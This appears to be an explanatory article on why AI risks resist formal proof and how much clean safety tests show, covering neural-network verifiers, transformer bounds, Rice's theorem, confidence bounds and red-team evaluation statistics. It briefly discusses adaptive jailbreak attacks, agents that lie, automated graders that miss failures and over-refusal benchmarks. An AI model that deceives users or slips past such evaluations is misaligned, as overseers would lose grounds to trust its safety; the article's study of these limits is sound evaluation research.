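VGGNet16 is a well-known image classifier with about 13.5 million ReLU units, so the claim is wrong as stated. Small networks can also be hard to verify. The flight controller has only 275 parameters, but its property concerns stability over a range of flight states, and only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of the 68 true cases.

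How hard a network is to verify depends more on other factors than on its number of units. An image generator with five inputs has a small region to search, even if it has millions of parameters. Smaller perturbations leave fewer ReLUs unstable, and some training methods are designed to make a network easier to verify.

The VGGNet16 result covers only 18 properties, each about one image, so it doesn't show that the network is robust on images in general. The properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because the vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks leave out problems that simple linear bounds could solve.

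Memory also limits how large a network can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with one layer of 262,144 units, which took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, or half that on each of two. The experiment measured only memory, and a bound that can be computed may still be too loose to prove anything.

### Transformers

Chatbots use transformers, which are harder to verify than ordinary ReLU networks of similar size. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which in an image are small patches. In a step called attention, it computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to take an average.

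Both the multiplication and the softmax are hard to bound with linear functions. For the multiplication, if two numbers q and k each lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. When q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1, but the first bound gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. When q is −1 and k is 1, the first bound is exact.

An established method always uses the first bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so Liu, Zhang and Zhao can write the better bound with a ReLU and then apply existing relaxation methods for ReLUs. They tried this on 1,400 problems with 10 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT.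 The new bounds were tighter for most problems, but the method was somewhat slower. The paper still describes transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

Softmax is difficult to verify because each weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of the problem exactly, by finding the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values when each score can vary within a known range. The average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. In the lowest average, the tokens with the smallest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by value and check only the K + 1 ways to divide the list. For 16 tokens, that reduces 65,536 combinations to 17.

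The tests used small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches as tokens. With ε at 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20 to 78 percent. With ε at 0.05, it rose from almost nothing to 26 percent. For models that recognized all ten digits, the new method certified only about 1 percent with ε at 0.03.

The 2026 competition's vision transformers were a little more realistic. They sorted small color photographs into ten categories, but they had only two or three layers and got about 60 percent of ordinary test images right. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of the 200 problems, even though each color value in an image could change by at most one step in 255.

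Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This could be a breakthrough, but a tool that wrongly answers "holds" would probably not be caught on this benchmark, because its makers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Verification results about language can sound broader than they are. One part of a competition benchmark concerns users asking a chatbot whether it is human, and another concerns medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a classifier with 128 hidden units then labels. The verifiers analyze only this classifier. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false.

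NeuralSAT's developers have also proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. But the vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to demonstrate FlashProve, has 400 billion. The successful proofs for transformers also concern classifiers that give one answer from a short list, whereas a chatbot writes thousands of tokens that each depend on the ones before.

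### What certified accuracy counts

Papers on robust image classifiers usually summarize their proofs as one percentage, called certified accuracy:

(test images classified correctly and proved robust) / (all test images)

Kaulen trained six such classifiers for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with changes of up to 2/255:

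| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

For the standard network, the verifier proved 6,604 statements, each covering every allowed change to one image. None of them covers an image outside the test set. For new images, 66 percent is an estimate from a sample, like the lender's failure rate. Its margin of error is about one percentage point either way if the test images are a random sample of the images that matter. Randomized smoothing, another popular method, also uses sampling to certify each individual image.

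Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wider network has the lower score, but the verifier ran out of time on more of its images. If all the unfinished images turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent. So the table shows which network the verifier could prove more about in the time allowed, which may not be the more robust one.

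Larger perturbations reduce both ordinary and certified accuracy. The standard-width network trained for perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 57 percent of ordinary images correctly, and its certified accuracy at that limit was 35 percent.

Papers also use different denominators. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted only correctly classified images in their results on handwritten digits, so their 78 percent isn't a certified accuracy in the sense above. If a network classifies 60 percent of images correctly, proving robustness for 78 percent of those would give a certified accuracy of about 47 percent.

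## Why can most risks of AI systems not be ruled out by proof?

Verifiers have proved thousands of statements about image classifiers, but nearly all of them concern small changes to particular pictures. Nobody has proved that a car's vision system recognizes every person in the road or that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer.

Five obstacles can prevent a proof. The property may have no precise definition, or it may describe a population, so that no single input can violate it. The network may have too many possible inputs to check. The program may draw its outputs at random. The harm may depend on people and events outside the program. Faster computers would help mainly with the number of inputs.

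### Defining "person" and "harmful"

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what property a verifier should check in the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. That part receives each image as a grid of numbers, and no known formula identifies the grids that show a person. If engineers had such a formula, they could run it in the car instead of the neural network.

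Local robustness needs no such formula, but a network that answers "cat" for every picture is perfectly robust.

Answers in ordinary language are harder still to check. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) compares checking whether a temperature is below 24 degrees with checking whether Paris is the capital of France. A computer can do the first by comparing two numbers, but for the second it needs to interpret the words and know something about the world. Capitals can at least be looked up in a reference book, whereas two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer is biased or appropriate.

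*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives an example from work on removing gender bias from the numbers that represent words. To remove the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female", the researchers had to decide which link was a stereotype. The right decision can also depend on facts that nobody has yet. An AI system might help a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar one.

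A company can replace "harmful" with something definite, such as a list of banned phrases or the verdict of a second model, but a proof would then be about the list or the verdict rather than harm itself. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a "judge" function that returns true or false for every output, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

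Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of its vision system, for example that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. That requirement is easy to write down and doesn't mention recognition. So for physical systems, engineers can sometimes do without the missing definition. More computing power won't help define "harmful", because people don't agree on what the word covers.

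### Lying, and other properties of reasoning

Sifakis separates behavioral properties, which depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which depend on what it knows and how it reasons. An agent that outputs "the Earth is flat" may be lying or mistaken, and the output is the same either way. Sifakis defines dishonesty like this:

says(x, p) and knows(x, not p)

Lying can be formally defined as an agent asserting p while its knowledge base records that p is false. This definition is precise, but most neural networks have only weights and no knowledge base, so a verifier has no record to check to determine whether the network knows that p is false.

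Sifakis proposes building agents around an explicit store of knowledge, goals and norms. We could then check whether an agent meets the definition, but only for what is in the store. If a learned component acted on information outside the store, the agent could mislead people without meeting the definition. Sifakis calls the assessment of cognitive properties an open research problem, so it is too early to call this obstacle permanent.

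### Properties of a population

Suppose the lender wants to approve women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men. No single application can violate that rule. In one town the loan program might approve 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women, a ratio of 0.9. In another town, where women have more debt, the same program might approve 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a ratio of 0.6.

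This obstacle is permanent because the property is defined partly by the population. The lender doesn't always have to sample, though. If it has all of last year's applications, it can run the program on every one and get an exact figure for that year. Boetius and colleagues' method can also prove a range for the rate once somebody specifies the distribution of applicants. But neither method can establish who will apply next year. The same limit applies to accuracy, default rates and most measures of bias between groups.

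### Too many inputs

In principle, a computer could test a network on every possible input of a fixed size. Melo and colleagues point out that this makes the problem decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer. But testing every input is infeasible in practice, because a chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for verifiers that cover whole regions of inputs at once, and the worst case is harder still for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a given transformer answer "yes". If inputs can have any length and the arithmetic is precise enough, no algorithm can answer this for every transformer. If input length is limited, or numbers have a fixed size as in real computers, an algorithm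 exists, but its worst-case running time is impractical.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, explain some of the difficulty. They studied a simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other. A fairly small transformer of this kind can contain a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 when N is 10. The shortest input that produces a "yes" can therefore be far too long to store, let alone find by searching.

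No real chatbot will ever receive an input that long. Großmann, who is pessimistic about verification in general, also accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The obstacle is the amount of computation that verification needs. Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than they could in 2017, but the largest language models may continue to require too much.

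### Random outputs

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program around it usually draws the next token at random. The softmax function that computes these probabilities never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding. If the program draws from the whole vocabulary, every possible text, however harmful, therefore has some chance of appearing. The claim that a chatbot never writes a particular text is then false, so it can't be proved.

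The risk depends on how likely a harmful output is and how many outputs the system produces. If the model gives each of a text's 100 tokens a probability of 1 percent, the whole text has a probability of 10^−200, which is small enough to ignore. If each token has a probability of 90 percent, the text appears about once in 38,000 attempts. A chatbot that fails once in a million answers still fails about ten times a day if it gives 10 million answers a day.

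Drawing outputs at random can also cause ordinary mistakes. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that the effect of changing one token in a transformer's input shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer. If the correct answer depends on that token, it may be only slightly more probable than a wrong answer, and a random draw can easily pick the wrong one.

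But developers can avoid randomness by always taking the most likely token, or limit it by dropping unlikely tokens before drawing one, which makes their probability exactly zero. A verifier can also treat the random numbers as another input and try to prove the property for all of them. None of these methods reduces the huge number of possible prompts.

### Harm outside the program

Sifakis describes a fleet of autonomous vehicles that blocked an intersection for hours. Each vehicle followed its own route-planning program, and none could clear the jam alone. A proof that no vehicle ever hits anything would not have ruled out the jam, because no vehicle hit anything.

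A proof can cover an AI system's surroundings if someone models them. For example, a self-driving car cannot keep a minimum distance from every object if another driver swerves into it, so a proof that it keeps this distance has to assume something about other drivers. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic. A model that allows for every conceivable behavior would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Seshia and colleagues suggest finding assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and having the car check whether they hold as it drives.

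Such assumptions might hold nearly all the time in a fenced-off factory, but on a city street somebody has to measure how often they fail, and more computing power won't remove the need for that measurement.

Großmann also argues that AI systems that each do what their owners intended could still cause harm together, through competition and feedback. They could also change the preferences by which people judge them. These arguments are mostly about what could happen, but even a perfect proof about one program wouldn't address these risks.

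### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another, more sweeping argument is that proofs of safety are mathematically impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

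No algorithm can determine, for every lending program, whether it ever approves an applicant whose debt exceeds their income. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program Q finishes. We would write a lending program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, approves everyone, including applicants whose debt exceeds their income. This program approves such an applicant exactly when Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

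Yet there is a short proof that the original loan program has this property. The theorem shows that no single method works for every program, including ones built around an arbitrary Q, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one program.

Despite Turing's result, engineers can prove that particular programs finish. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko) describes tools that do this and return "unknown" when they fail. Linux has a checker of this type for small programs called eBPF extensions. It admits only extensions that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*).

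Even a single program can be extremely hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Proving it safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

Rice's theorem applies more naturally to AI agents than to a network on its own, because it concerns programs in a language that can express every possible computation. Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with finite precision can't carry out every computation, but that an agent combining transformers with memory and simple tools can.

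Even an agent runs on a machine with finite memory, so every question about it is decidable in principle. Pérez-Acle shows that this is of limited help. If programs may run for at most an hour, a checker can find out what each one does by running it for an hour. But any checker that is always right must take roughly the whole hour on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

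Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every violation among the programs whose true status was known. These figures can't be applied to an AI agent's code, because that code isn't random.

### The incompleteness argument from Kolmogorov complexity

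Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* for a limit that applies even to single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros.

Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system can't prove a statement of the form

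P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x. If it could, a program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed search procedure and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, so K(x) isn't greater than n after all.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above some level of complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the part that can't be proved is K(x) > n. P(x) on its own may be easy to prove. If the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 60, anyone can compare the two numbers and confirm that the refusal follows the policy. Adding a million random digits to the applicant's file makes the record far more complex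 but doesn't make the comparison any harder.

Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But a fixed checker would have to read those proofs, so the supposed limit would apply to the checker too.

Incompleteness is a problem when a policy covers everything a program might ever do. For any sound set of rules for certifying programs as safe, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Sound rules can't certify this program, because it would then find the certificate and perform the action. Since there is no certificate to find, the program never performs the action and is safe. A person who accepts that the rules are sound can prove this, and so can a stronger set of rules.

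### Provable cases of bias and privacy

Some properties related to bias and privacy can be proved, although both are standard examples of risks that people can only measure. The loan program reads only income and debt, so two applicants who differ only in sex always get the same decision. This is true even in the town where women's approval rate is 0.6 times men's. If a small network took sex as an input, a verifier could check this property by comparing two copies of the network whose other inputs are identical. For a language model that reads application letters, "differ only in sex" has no exact meaning, because a name or a career break may also suggest the applicant's sex.

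Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output probabilities of a training procedure. The proof concerns the procedure, so a larger model doesn't make it harder. Melo and colleagues give a simpler example of a guarantee by design. If the last step of a network is a function that only returns values between 0 and 1, every output lies in that range, whatever the network learned.

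The claim that a property can only be measured therefore applies to a particular model and a particular definition of that property. The table shows which obstacles apply to some of the properties discussed here.

| Property | No precise definition | Describes a population | Too many inputs | Random outputs | Depends on surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan program refuses everyone whose debt exceeds their income | – | – | – | – | – |
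| A small network treats applicants who differ only in sex alike | – | – | – | – | – |
| One person's data has a limited effect on training | – | – | – | – | – |
| Small changes to one image never alter a large network's answer | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Women's approval rate is at least 0.8 times men's | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| A vision system recognizes every person | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| A language-model agent never lies | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
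| A fleet of robotaxis never blocks an intersection | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| A chatbot never gives a harmful answer | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

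## How much does a clean test result show?

Even if nobody can prove that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, its developer can send it a few hundred harmful requests and read the replies. If none of the replies is harmful, the true failure rate may be zero, or failures may be rare enough that none turned up in the test. A short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose the trials are independent, so that one result carries no information about the next. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n trials succeed is

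(1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, 520 trials will all succeed only 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result makes that rate hard to believe. If p is 0.1 percent, they will all succeed 59 percent of the time, so a clean result is no surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

When a test has no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For 520 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174. For 2,100, it is 0.14 percent, or one in 701.

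The 95 percent means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will get a figure below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below 1 in 174 may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what was known about the chatbot before the test.

Lowering the confidence level makes the same test result look better, because it lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in 100 trials, the bound is 3.0 percent at 95 percent confidence but 2.3 percent at 90 percent, the level used in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026). Any such bound applies only to requests like the ones tested.

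### When some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time. For an interval with both a lower and an upper bound, statisticians allow 2.5 percent on each side.

The lender's program failed on 12 of 1,000 applications. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its failure rate runs from 0.6 to 2.1 percent. The one-sided upper bound is 1.94 percent, just under the lender's limit of 2 percent. One more failure would have raised that bound to 2.06 percent.

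Small samples give wide intervals for a failure rate. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6 percent with an interval from 1.9 to 6.1 percent. For Anthropic's Claude alone, they found 3 in 90, a similar rate of 3.3 percent, but the interval is wider, from 0.7 to 9.4 percent.

Comparisons are even less certain. There were 6 failures in 72 cases with one set of instructions and 1 in 72 with no special instructions. The interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so there may be no real difference.

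### One failure in a billion

Testers need about three billion trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion trials. Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago, because a common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with exactly that failure rate would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

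Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the testing would take. They assumed a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years.

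They also considered a shortcut, extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as testers find and fix its bugs. For the six programs they examined, finding just the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

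Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is therefore one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more clean hours needs to have seen a billion already. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. A good record with similar products doesn't justify much confidence either. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, a similar analysis gives a one-in-twelve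 chance that the next one will fall short.

People often cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. They also note that computers had since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. When such tests are possible, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct.

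If each chatbot answer costs a tenth of a cent, three billion answers cost $3 million, which a large company could pay. But nobody could read them all. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check before they could call the result clean.

### How often an unsafe model passes

Published safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass with no harmful answers at all. (Red-teaming is another name for adversarial testing.)

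| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first three columns match three of the eight test suites that Kaur audited: XSTest (250 prompts), AdvBench (520), and one version of SafetyBench (2,100). To keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is that large.

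Comparing two models takes more data than ruling out a high rate of harmful answers for one. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and a new version halves that rate. The eight suites would detect the improvement between 15 and 59 percent of the time, depending on their size. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit considers only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. So the audit shows what tests of these sizes could establish, and it doesn't rank the suites by quality.

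Kaur then asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two possibilities, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is only half of p. A clean result is likelier if the rate is lower, and it multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50 percent to about 43. With p at 1 in 100, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of nearly 14, so the same clean result is strong evidence against it.

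One failure in 520 trials can still count in a model's favor. We would expect about five failures at a rate of 1 in 100, and between two and three at half that rate. A single failure therefore favors the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. But if we compare a rate below about 1 in 380 with half that rate, a single failure favors the higher one and so counts against the model.

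For very rare harms, even a large test with a clean result shows little. Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run, and requires a clean result to at least halve the odds on the higher rate. No test of that size or smaller can do this if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

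This limit depends on the assumptions. A developer that could run and grade 10 million prompts would lower it a hundredfold. Distinguishing a rate of p from p/2 takes more trials than distinguishing p from zero. Still, 100,000 clean trials put an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the harm rate, which may be all a developer needs to know.

### Attacks that break every model

Skilled attackers adapt to the model's replies, so they can learn more from a few attempts than a fixed list of prompts can from thousands. Kaur extends the formula to cover them. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If n independent attacks all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

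[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. Now suppose a fixed list of prompts elicits harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model and half as often from a safe one. It would take about 4,400 clean results from that list to lower the odds by the same factor.

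Now suppose the attack works on 90 percent of models of both kinds. The fraction is 1, so a failed attack doesn't help the tester tell which kind of model they have. If the figures are 90 and 85 percent, even five failed attacks are weaker evidence than the one failure above. Red-teaming reports usually give only the share of attacks that succeeded, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and the real values are difficult to measure. To estimate q₁, testers need a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but rarely publish how well the attacks work on them. Estimating q₀ requires a model known to be safe, which is harder to obtain.

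The count n is also easy to inflate. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has carried out one attack. A second independent trial has to start from scratch.

### Related questions and repeated runs

Prompts on a fixed list may not be independent either. Authors of test suites often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

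1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound for a clean result rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.9 percent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

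*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of operating conditions gives no false alarms in 54 results and lowers the bound to 5.4 percent. But the 54 results still come from 20 components, and the paper bases its verdict on the 13.9 percent bound.

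Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's published results for Claude 2 include a test with 328 prompts, 4 of which produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were worse than the refusal. The share of responses that were worse is therefore missing, though it matters most to users because they receive individual responses. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

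Treating repeated answers as separate questions can make a result look far more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analyzing such tests, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

A model may refuse a request today and answer it tomorrow, so running each question only once can be unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict from 20 responses to the same prompt. The verdict from a single response differed for about 7.5 percent of prompts, and the majority verdict from three responses differed for about 5 percent. A majority verdict can also hide failures, because a prompt that produces three harmful answers in 20 still counts as safe.

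An average score can't show whether an AI agent's failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that ran each task five times with 14 leading models. One agent might always fail the same 30 percent of tasks, while another fails every task 30 percent of the time. Both score 70 percent, but only the first has weak spots that its developer can find and fix.

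### A benchmark and the questions it stands for

How much the extra runs help depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

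If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 90 of the 100 questions on a test right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90 percent. But those 100 questions are only a sample of the possible ones. If they were drawn at random, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all possible questions, runs from 82 to 95 percent. Asking the same questions again won't narrow that interval, so the tester will have to write new ones to narrow it.

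When a model's answers vary, repeated runs reduce the uncertainty about each question but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak. NIST's announcement *New Report* reports this for some of the 22 models tested. It also says the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy but makes intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy.

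Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability together. The model gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For example, the tested systems averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set that used simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores differed less between questions.

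### Errors by automated graders

Everything so far assumes that someone can tell a failure from a success. In large tests, that someone is often another language model. Suppose the grader flags a share c of the real failures and a share f of the acceptable answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the relation

measured rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate (p) is 1 percent, and the grader catches 90 percent of failures (c) but also wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers (f). The measured failure rate is then 2.9 percent, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms.

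Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the result look clean. If a grader catches only half of the failures, never raises a false alarm, and flags nothing in 520 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.15 percent, twice what it would be if the grader caught every failure.

Feng and colleagues correct for both errors by estimating c and f from a small set of answers that people have also graded. They convert the highest acceptable failure rate into a limit on the measured rate, then lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in c and f. They want a model whose true failure rate is too high to be approved no more than 5 percent of the time. If the grader is accurate enough, this method approves more of the good models than relying on the human grades alone.

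In the paper's main example, people grade 100 answers, a model grades 10,000, and the acceptable failure rate is 25 percent. The method would be much harder to use for rare failures. If 1 percent of answers are failures, the 100 that people grade will include about one, which is too few to estimate how many failures the model misses.

Graders also disagree with one another. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 answers from four chatbots to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 44 percent of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17 percent. The wording of the grading instructions hardly mattered.

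Adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of grader. A test with 10,000 answers and one grader can therefore have a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. In this experiment and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than Messing's corrected ones. Using three graders and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the error by about half at nine times the cost. But averaging several graders won't help if they all make the same mistake, so testers still need some human grades.

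### Proving part of the input space safe

Testing for rare failures takes many trials because nearly every trial succeeds and adds little information. Testers need fewer trials if they skip inputs that can't cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens about once in 176 inputs. The paper's tool proves that smaller inputs are safe and then samples only the rest, so each trial is about 176 times as informative.

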